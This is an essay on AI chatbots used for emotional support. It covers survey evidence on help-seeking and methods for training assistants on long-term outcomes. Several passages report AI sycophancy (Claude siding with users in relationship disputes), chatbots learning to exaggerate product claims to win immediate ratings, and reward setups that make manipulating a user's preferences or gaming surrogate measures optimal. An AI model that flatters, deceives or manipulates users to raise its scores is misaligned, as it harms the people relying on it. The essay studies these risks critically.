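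In a poll by KFF (2026), an American health-policy organisation, 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health advice in the past year were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 42% had followed up with a mental health professional. Even if none of the dissatisfied users had followed up, about 43% of all users were satisfied and hadn't followed up either. Some of them needed nothing more, and others may have had an illness that was getting worse, but a satisfaction score wouldn't distinguish between the two groups.

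### Choosing an AI the next time

Most of the experimental evidence is about whom people choose to ask. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. On average, people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental, and the difference in expected judgment was larger.

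In two of the experiments, the researchers then ignored people's choices and randomly assigned them to text with an AI or another participant for five minutes. The AI got better ratings than the human only from people who had chosen an AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one in future, whichever partner they had wanted. So someone who had wanted a human and didn't think the AI was any better could still become more inclined to use it, and their rating of the conversation wouldn't show it.

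Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, apparently the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues described earlier. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations became personal. This agrees with the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which sycophantic AI weakened people's preference for taking problems to friends and family.

But the preferences people state may not match whom they ask for help. The human in the five-minute experiments was also a stranger, and Joan might prefer an AI to a stranger but still prefer her sister to both.

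### Delays that last for years

Long before chatbots were common, people with mental disorders often waited years to see a professional. Wang, Berglund and Kessler (2005) reported on interviews with 9,282 American adults about when each disorder began and when they first sought treatment. Among those who eventually sought it, the typical delay was 6 to 8 years for mood disorders, such as depression, and 9 to 23 years for anxiety disorders.

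Newer estimates of treatment delays are mostly shorter, but still run to years. *Treatment rates and delays for mental and substance use disorders* (Birrell, Prior and colleagues, 2025) found median delays of 3 years for mood disorders and 11 for anxiety disorders in Australian interviews from 2020 to 2022. Only 33% of people with a mood disorder sought treatment within a year of onset. In Qatar, the medians were 6 years for mood disorders and 5 for anxiety disorders, according to *Lifetime prevalence, risk, and treatment of mood and anxiety disorders*.

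These figures rely on people remembering when their symptoms began, sometimes decades earlier. They also leave out everyone who never sought treatment, so they understate how long people go without it.

If Joan had a mood disorder and waited the Australian median of about three years to see a professional, she would fill in about 156 Sunday forms first. No single week without an appointment would look unusual. ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so surveys of this kind can't yet show whether AI has lengthened or shortened an 11-year delay.

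Prompt treatment would be the wrong comparison for AI users, since many people would have waited years anyway. Younger Australians were already seeking treatment sooner than older generations had. If that trend continues, it could hide a delay caused by AI, or make AI appear to speed up treatment when it has no effect.

### Who turns to AI for advice?

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first nationally representative survey of young Americans on this subject, conducted in February and March 2025. The survey found that 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous, and that 92.7% of those users found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

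By November 2025 the share had risen to 19.2%, according to McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. But the share of users who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Multiplying the figures shows that about 8.6% of all young people asked at least monthly in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from occasional users, although the wording of the questions changed slightly.

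In the second survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, but they may still have told someone about the problem itself. A girl could tell her mother that she was miserable at school without mentioning ChatGPT.

One in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Among those under 30, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Estimates vary a good deal with the question and who answers it. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found a much higher share in a commercial online panel, but they warn that their 1,805 respondents don't represent the country.

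| Source | Americans surveyed | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | Aged 12 to 21 | Ever, for advice when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | Aged 12 to 21 | Ever, for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Ueda and colleagues, October 2025 | Online panel aged 18 to 49 | For mental health support in a typical week | 35.3% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | All adults | For emotional support | 10% |
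| KFF, February to March 2026 | All adults | For mental health advice in the past year | 16% |

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a broader range of personal questions. It classified about 6% of a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. Relationships were the main topic in 12% of these requests. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in a quarter of the relationship conversations, for instance because it agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Joan would probably find it harder to ask her sister for help after an answer like that. Anthropic reports less of this behaviour in its next models.

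### Would they have asked anyone else?

An AI can replace a request for help from a person only if the user would otherwise have made one. Suppose 100 people take a problem to an AI, and 60 of them would otherwise have asked someone. If the AI replaces a quarter of those requests, 15 people no longer ask. If it also encourages a quarter of the other 40 to ask someone, 10 more people ask, so overall 5 fewer people ask for help. If only 40 of the 100 would otherwise have asked, the same rates lead 5 more people to ask.

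A simple count of requests for help also gives every request equal weight. One person finally telling a doctor about suicidal thoughts may matter more than several people not complaining to a friend about work.

The surveys suggest that both kinds of user are common. In the November survey by McBain and colleagues, about 30% of young people who had used a chatbot for advice had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months, compared with about 19% of those who hadn't used one (calculated from the published percentages). The users who had talked to a doctor can evidently ask for help, so AI could be adding to that help or replacing some of it. Ueda and colleagues found that people with no close friend to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI for support, which is a reason to doubt that most users have nobody else.

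KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among people who had used AI for any kind of health advice, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Some users also told Claude that they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Many of these people may not have seen a professional even without AI, though they might have asked a friend.

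In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, from people or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, because someone can ask about a quarrel without mentioning everyone they have already told. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead.

### Seeing professionals less, or more

Ueda and colleagues asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI for support. Of these, 28.4% reported fewer visits, 14.3% reported more, and the rest reported no change. Among heavy users, half reported fewer visits, but that group had only 83 people.

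The result looks quite different when people still in treatment are counted separately.

| AI users | Fewer visits | No change | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing a professional (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |

Neither row isolates the effect of AI. The second row includes everyone who gave up therapy, whether because of a chatbot, the cost or recovery. The first row looks better than it should because it excludes everyone who stopped. Heavy use might also follow the loss of a therapist rather than cause it.

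Asking people what they would have done without AI tests more directly whether it replaces help from others. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what it told them. The survey covered all kinds of health problems, and some of those visits may have been unnecessary. People may also misjudge what they would have done. The survey also found that 46% of people who had used AI for health information felt more confident talking to a provider because of it, and 22% thought it had helped them identify a problem earlier.

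*AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a small survey of Saudi women, found that those who used AI more were less inclined to seek professional help. The researchers recruited far fewer women than planned and note that women already reluctant to see a professional may have turned to AI for that reason.

There is even less evidence about requests to friends and family. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people reported slightly more social support after two weeks without AI, but people can have support without asking for it. No published study appears to have followed people's requests for help for many months after they began confiding in an AI.

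Such a study could follow people for one year instead of 11. If 33% of people with a new mood disorder normally seek treatment within a year, a trial with about 1,300 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28%. It would be hard to find that many people soon after their symptoms began, when many haven't yet noticed a problem.

### When a chatbot leads to a therapist

Some chatbots are designed to get people into treatment. In England, people can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a public service for anxiety and depression, without seeing a GP first. Some of these services have a commercial chatbot, Limbic Access, on their websites to help people do this. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, co-written by some of the product's developers, describes how the chatbot collects contact details, checks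 eligibility and asks about symptoms, including with the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, then adds the answers to the referral record. After a pilot with 7,176 patients, the company extended the chatbot to more services.

Habicht and colleagues (2024) found that a self-referral chatbot for these services increased referrals overall, especially among minority groups such as bisexual and non-binary people. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, which recounts their study, adds that people from gender minorities valued seeking support without a human judging them. The privacy that lets Joan avoid telling her sister can therefore help someone else start seeking therapy.

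A referral isn't yet treatment, and people who open a therapy service's website have usually already noticed a problem and decided to do something about it. The chatbot helps them ask for help, then refers them. Joan's assistant doesn't end its conversations with a referral, although it could suggest one. Some people already use general-purpose chatbots when deciding whether to get help. In KFF's poll, 7% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care.

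The people who most need a suggestion to involve someone else may not welcome it. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more severe people's problems were, the less they wanted an AI to escalate a crisis. If they also gave lower ratings to replies that made this suggestion, training on those ratings would make such replies rarer for the people at greatest risk.

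## Can training take slow outcomes into account without new harms?

If training on ratings makes an assistant less likely to send people to a doctor or a sister, developers could reward long-term outcomes, such as whether Joan still has people to call two years later. They could also predict that outcome from early signs, ask for ratings later, or keep friendships out of the reward and use them to check the finished assistant. All of these could help somewhat, but the more directly the reward depends on Joan's friendships, the stronger the assistant's incentive to interfere with them.

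### Rewarding the late outcome

A developer could ask users to rate their available support from 0 to 10, ask again a year later, and reward the assistant according to the change. For a user who receives 50 replies a week, this would give one number for 2,600 replies.

Suppose each comforting reply lowers the later score by 0.0002 points, so that a year of them lowers it by about half a point, and that the standard deviation of scores between people is 2. These numbers are invented. The table shows how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

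| What differs between the two groups | Loss a year later | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.0002 points | 1.6 billion |
| One week of replies | 0.01 points | 630,000 |
| A whole year of replies | 0.52 points | 230 |

A year-long trial with a few hundred people can compare two ways for a model to behave, but no company has enough users to measure the effect of a single reply. Penalising every reply equally when a relationship weakens would also penalise harmless ones, so the credit-assignment problem remains. A reward model might still learn that certain kinds of reply tend to come before a relationship weakens. But lonely people ask different questions and therefore get different replies, and the model could end up penalising the kinds of reply they need.

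Measuring outcomes over a year also delays the results. Experiments on online platforms typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. By the time a year's results are in, the developer has probably replaced the model. A finding about a broad habit, such as never asking about friends, may still apply to the new model, but one about particular phrases probably won't.

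### Predicting it from early signs

Cancer researchers who can't wait years for survival data sometimes look at whether a tumour has shrunk. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such early measurements, called surrogate outcomes, into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

Let Y be the late outcome, S the early measurements, and X what researchers knew about each person at the start. The method needs an older set of data on people whom researchers followed long enough to observe Y. From these data they estimate the surrogate index:

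index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This is the average late outcome among people with the same early measurements and the same starting point. In a new, short trial, the researchers calculate the index for each participant. If they assigned people at random, then:

predicted long-term effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

Suppose Y is the number of people someone could call in a crisis after two years, and older data give this index:

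index = 1 + 0.3 × (friends and relatives in touch this fortnight) + 0.5 × (1 if the person told someone about their last upset, otherwise 0)

In a four-week trial, a new version of the assistant raises the first number by 0.2 and the share who told someone from 50% to 60%. The predicted gain is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.11 more people to call per user, or about one more for every nine users.

The prediction is right only under strong assumptions. The most important, called surrogacy, is that among people with the same S and X, the version they used makes no further difference to Y. Every effect the assistant has on Joan's friendships over two years would have to show up in the early measurements. The older data must also be comparable with the new trial, so that the same early answers lead to the same later outcomes. That might not hold if the older data come from people who had no AI to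 confide in.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee surrogacy, and Athey and colleagues show that the data can't test it when the treatment and the late outcome are in separate datasets, as they are here. There is also reason to doubt surrogacy for an assistant, because Joan goes on using it for two years, whereas a job-training course ends. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent product change keeps affecting people after the short experiment, which breaks the usual surrogacy assumption.

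Hidden differences between people can also break it. Outgoing people are in touch with more friends now and will probably have more friends in two years, so the 0.3 partly reflects their personality. An assistant that gets a shy man to send three messages doesn't make him outgoing. In the worst case, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox, the early measure goes up while the late outcome goes down. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for dealing with such hidden factors.

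The method has worked in at least one demanding test. Athey and colleagues used data from a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them from participants' first six quarters and the records of the other three sites. The estimates came close to the effect on employment measured directly over nine years, and were more precise than that measurement. But the early period lasted a year and a half, and employment is an unusually good predictor of later employment.

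The experts at the workshop similarly found that a complicated index often does little better than an early reading of the outcome itself. For Joan, that would mean asking about available support after a month instead of inferring it from her mood. But support may hardly have changed by then. Among the English school-leavers, closeness to friends fell by only about 0.1 points a month on a ten-point scale, even though they were going through an unusually big transition.

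### What happens when training raises the early signs

A surrogate index that predicts well may stop doing so once somebody tries to raise it. In the invented index, each extra person Joan is in touch with adds 0.3 to her predicted support. If predicted support becomes the reward, an assistant could score well by suggesting every Sunday that she send a heart to seven relatives. If this puts her in touch with two more people each fortnight, the index rises by 0.6, more than five times the gain in the trial. But she might be no closer to any of them, and a cousin who gets a heart every Sunday may start to ignore her messages.

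The figure of 0.3 came from people who got in touch because they wanted to talk. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If people click on informative adverts because they are interested in the product, clicks predict purchases. An advertiser who then switches to clickbait gets clicks from people who aren't interested in the product. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates, such as time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks, because one measure is easier to raise than several. This only reduces the problem, since training may still raise all of them without improving the long-term outcome.

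One expert at the workshop used notifications as an example of the same problem. Past experiments might show that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise day-7 activity, but that activity may no longer predict activity on day 60.

Surrogates learned from experiments avoid some of these errors, because the early measures in those experiments changed for a known reason. But a developer needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, all involving similar changes to the product. Nobody seems to have published even one experiment on AI assistants and friendships that lasted a year.

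### What recommender systems aimed for

Companies that run social media and video sites have faced this problem for longer than AI developers have, and their experience is partly reassuring. Most of the workshop's experts thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. Microsoft had found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of long ones.

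Waiting for early revenue figures isn't always enough, though. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy designed to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, but one designed to maximise a surrogate index did well. The index combined early signs according to how well they predicted revenue over 18 months.

The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list are also the cases most like Joan's. Several involve the quality of what people see.

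| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

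An assistant that always soothes may resemble clickbait in that it pleases people each time but disappoints them eventually. The analogy is limited because the later result in the last column is still use of the platform in all three cases. A company that measures activity for two years will notice if clickbait annoys people, because they leave. But if comfort weakens Joan's friendships, she may use the assistant more, so measuring activity could miss the harm.

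That is the trouble with the "long-term value" that recommender companies turned to, which in practice usually meant retention. The workshop's standard problem was to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how many people would use a service each day six months later. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may have a similar problem. A developer could make that prediction perfectly without learning anything about Joan's sister. Some platforms have tried asking users about their wellbeing or nudging them to take breaks, according to Denton and colleagues, but optimising for long-term wellbeing remains unsolved there too.

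### Asking for the rating later

Another possibility is to keep asking people for ratings but wait until they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a version that doesn't require waiting, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

When someone rates shopping advice straight away, they have to guess whether they will like the product. A chatbot can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating, so training on immediate ratings rewards exaggeration. In RLHS, a language model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the rater sees this before rating the advice. Falsely claiming that a television has an 8K screen no longer helps the chatbot's rating, because the simulated customer takes the television home and finds that it doesn't have one.

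Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. Another language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. When it rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training but customers' outcomes got worse. Both improved when it rated the advice in hindsight, after seeing the simulated outcomes.

They then had 200 people shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot in invented scenarios. Buying a product that lacked a feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

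| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, customers liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, which is a problem for anyone relying on quick ratings. The rest of the table shows that hindsight can make a big difference when the outcome is clear. But participants learned the outcome moments after choosing, so the study covers only minutes.

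Simulating a year of Joan's life would be much harder. A simulator can look up whether a television has an 8K screen, but it would have to predict how her sister responds to fewer calls, and no one has good data on that. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because the chatbot can't gain by distorting predictions that don't depend on what it told the user. That removes an incentive to mislead, but it doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator predicts that sisters always forgive a long silence, training will favour comfort for everyone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

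Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, waited for real events instead. They built BITE, a browser extension that prompted people to rate certain conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It prompted them to rate a conversation again when an email on the same subject appeared later, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip.

Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 of the 182 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer 40 times, and 32 of those changes lowered it. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

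This was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045). If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 21%. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, and few were about relationships. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so the study shows that developers can collect delayed ratings but not that training on them helps.

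They admit that people's second ratings may suffer from hindsight bias. A more serious problem over longer periods is that the assistant may have changed the person who gives the rating, and waiting longer makes this more likely. If Joan gets used to having no confidant, she may look back after two years and sincerely rate the midnight conversations 5 out of 5.

### Using slow measures as a check

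A developer can also leave friendships out of the reward. The developer trains the assistant as usual, then has researchers follow a few hundred volunteers in a trial like the two-year one outlined earlier. If people lose support faster with one version than with another, the developer changes the written rules for how the assistant should behave. One rule might tell the assistant to ask whether anybody else knows about a personal problem that someone keeps bringing up.

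The developer can apply a rule prompted by one model to next year's model, although it would be wise to test the rule again. Nobody has to work out which of 2,600 replies did the damage. The workshop's experts agreed that even a few long experiments are very valuable, and irreplaceable, for checking whether short-term measures can be trusted.

Companies won't wait two years before each release, but they could use early signs as an alarm, for example by delaying a release if users in a four-week trial become less willing to confide in people. A surrogate index is safer as an alarm than as a reward, because training isn't searching for ways to raise it. The slower study would then show whether the alarm had predicted later harm.

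The check becomes less reliable if a company uses it too often. Suppose the company tests 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the best friendship score. On average, the winner will score almost 1.9 standard errors above its true value through luck alone. If the company does this every few months, it is slowly optimising the score, even though the score is never part of the reward. The company could keep some measures out of these decisions, such as the answers from participants' friends, and look at them only occasionally.

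A rule can also fail if users give a thumbs-down whenever the assistant mentions their friends, because training on those ratings will work against the rule unless the developer gives the rule enough weight. Denton and colleagues also point out that training on written principles usually still judges one reply at a time. Each question about Joan's sister may be kind and sensible, but Joan probably skips the fortieth. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues gave no sign that encouraging human contact helps, so a developer should test such a rule before relying on it.

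A company may also see a bad result and do nothing. Publishing the study plan in advance, or having outsiders run the study, would make a bad result harder to ignore.

### Would a longer horizon make the assistant more manipulative?

A reward that covers years could encourage the assistant to influence what Joan wants as well as what she has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which people's preferences can change and the AI can influence them.

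In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the first time earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time earns +100. Over H steps, constantly showing him conspiracy theories earns:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This comes to −100 for one step, 0 for two and +800 for ten. Converting Bob is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps, because the reward includes his approval after the conversion.

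An assistant rewarded on how satisfied Joan is with her friendships after two years could raise its score by lowering her expectations. If the reward counted her friends instead, the assistant might score higher by talking her out of a job in another city or making her anxious about evenings alone. Training could produce this behavior without anyone programming it, by reinforcing replies that happened to have these effects and scored well.

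Judging everything by what Joan wanted at the start has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those ways of thinking, although he might have come to question them. Similarly, if Joan wanted only comfort in January, an assistant trained on her January wishes would still give her only comfort in December.

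They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find fault with all of them. Some reward influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the AI's best option is often to do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a perfect theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

A shorter horizon reduces the incentive to change people slowly, but it brings back the original problem of favouring comfort, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create other incentives to influence people. One compromise is to reward each reply immediately, based on a judge's opinion of its likely long-term effects. The judge, a person or another model, might score a question about Joan's sister highly even if Joan would rate it poorly. The assistant gains nothing from a plan that takes six months to work, because the reward for each reply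 is settled as soon as the judge has read it.

The judge's forecasts could be wrong, and the assistant may learn to write replies that only look good for friendships. Liang and colleagues found much the same weakness in immediate ratings. Still, a judge's mistake about one reply seems less dangerous than an assistant with a two-year incentive to manage someone's life, and the mistake is easier to check.

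The incentive to manipulate people is weakest when slow measures serve only as a check, because they are never part of the reward. But a developer that keeps picking the versions that score best on those measures could still select a manipulative one. Researchers should therefore read some of the conversations as well as the scores, to see how the assistant got people to call their friends.

### Relatives who are better left alone

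Rewarding contact could push some people back towards relatives who hurt them. For example, a man who stopped speaking to his violent father three years ago might mention feeling guilty at Christmas. A reply that persuaded him to ring home would be rewarded because he would be in touch with one more relative. If the reward left 95 people in 100 better off by 0.2 points and the other five worse off by 2 points, the average would still rise by 0.09 points, so neither training nor a comparison of averages would reveal the harm.

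The best reply is to reward available support instead of contact. The man would never list his father among the people he could turn to, so training on that measure would not reward the call. An assistant could also ask him whom he would like to see more of, which might be his old football team, and stop bringing up anyone he doesn't name.

Even this doesn't protect everyone. Someone with a controlling partner may name that partner as the only person they can turn to, because the partner has driven the others away. A rule to "involve other people" should let the user choose whom to involve and include professionals as an option. Researchers should also report how many people ended up worse off, and look at what happened to them, instead of relying on the average.

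### The privacy of users and their friends

To reward an assistant directly for its effect on friendships, a company would need to know who its users' friends are. A list of whom Joan would call in a crisis, with dates and notes on how close she feels to each person, would be useful to advertisers, divorce lawyers and blackmailers. It would also contain information about people who may never have used the assistant, such as her sister.

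BITE shows that researchers can collect later outcomes more carefully than this. It kept people's browsing history on their own computers and asked to share only the part between a conversation and the related email, which participants could refuse each time. Most were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. But the extension also had to read emails in Gmail to know when to ask, and although the participants had agreed to that, the people who wrote to them presumably had not.

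The company doesn't need this information about all its users to check a release. A few hundred paid volunteers would be enough to detect an effect of the size assumed earlier, and a university could hold their data. Participants could keep the names on their own phones and report only how many people they had added or lost. If researchers wanted to question Joan's sister, they could ask Joan to pass on an invitation and let her sister decide. Training on late outcomes would need data from far more people, so it would intrude on privacy much more.

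Volunteers who agree to all this may differ from other users, and people with a controlling partner or a secret relationship are perhaps the least likely to join. The data would then miss their experiences, but collecting data on everyone's friendships without asking would be a poor remedy.

### What if Joan just wants comfort?

People often have good reasons to want comfort and nothing else. After a twelve-hour shift, Joan may know that she should ring her sister but not want a computer to tell her so. A friend who answered every complaint with advice to see more people would be tiresome too. There is also something unpleasant about a company deciding how many friends its customers should have.

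Denton and colleagues take this objection seriously. They ask developers to say whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings has also made these choices, in favour of what the user feels at that moment, but usually without saying so. Denton and colleagues don't want developers to give up immediate benefits, or to impose one fixed idea of a good life, since ideas of wellbeing differ between people and cultures.

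Much of the conflict disappears if the assistant comforts Joan at midnight and saves its questions about her sister for Saturday morning. It can also ask her on a calm day whether she wants such reminders, and ask again every few months in case she changes her mind. Anderson and colleagues propose a similar mode that people could turn off.

Some people will turn the prompts off and lose touch with friends they would later have liked to keep. For adults who understand the choice, that may be an acceptable loss if the alternative is an assistant that overrules them. This argument is weaker for a 14-year-old, or for someone too depressed to imagine wanting company again, and a developer might reasonably keep some prompts on for them.

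Joan's choice also affects her sister, who loses someone to confide in if the calls stop. Denton and colleagues want developers to weigh such harms to other people. But few of us would want our relatives to have a say in how our assistant talks to us, even if they would be hurt when we called less.
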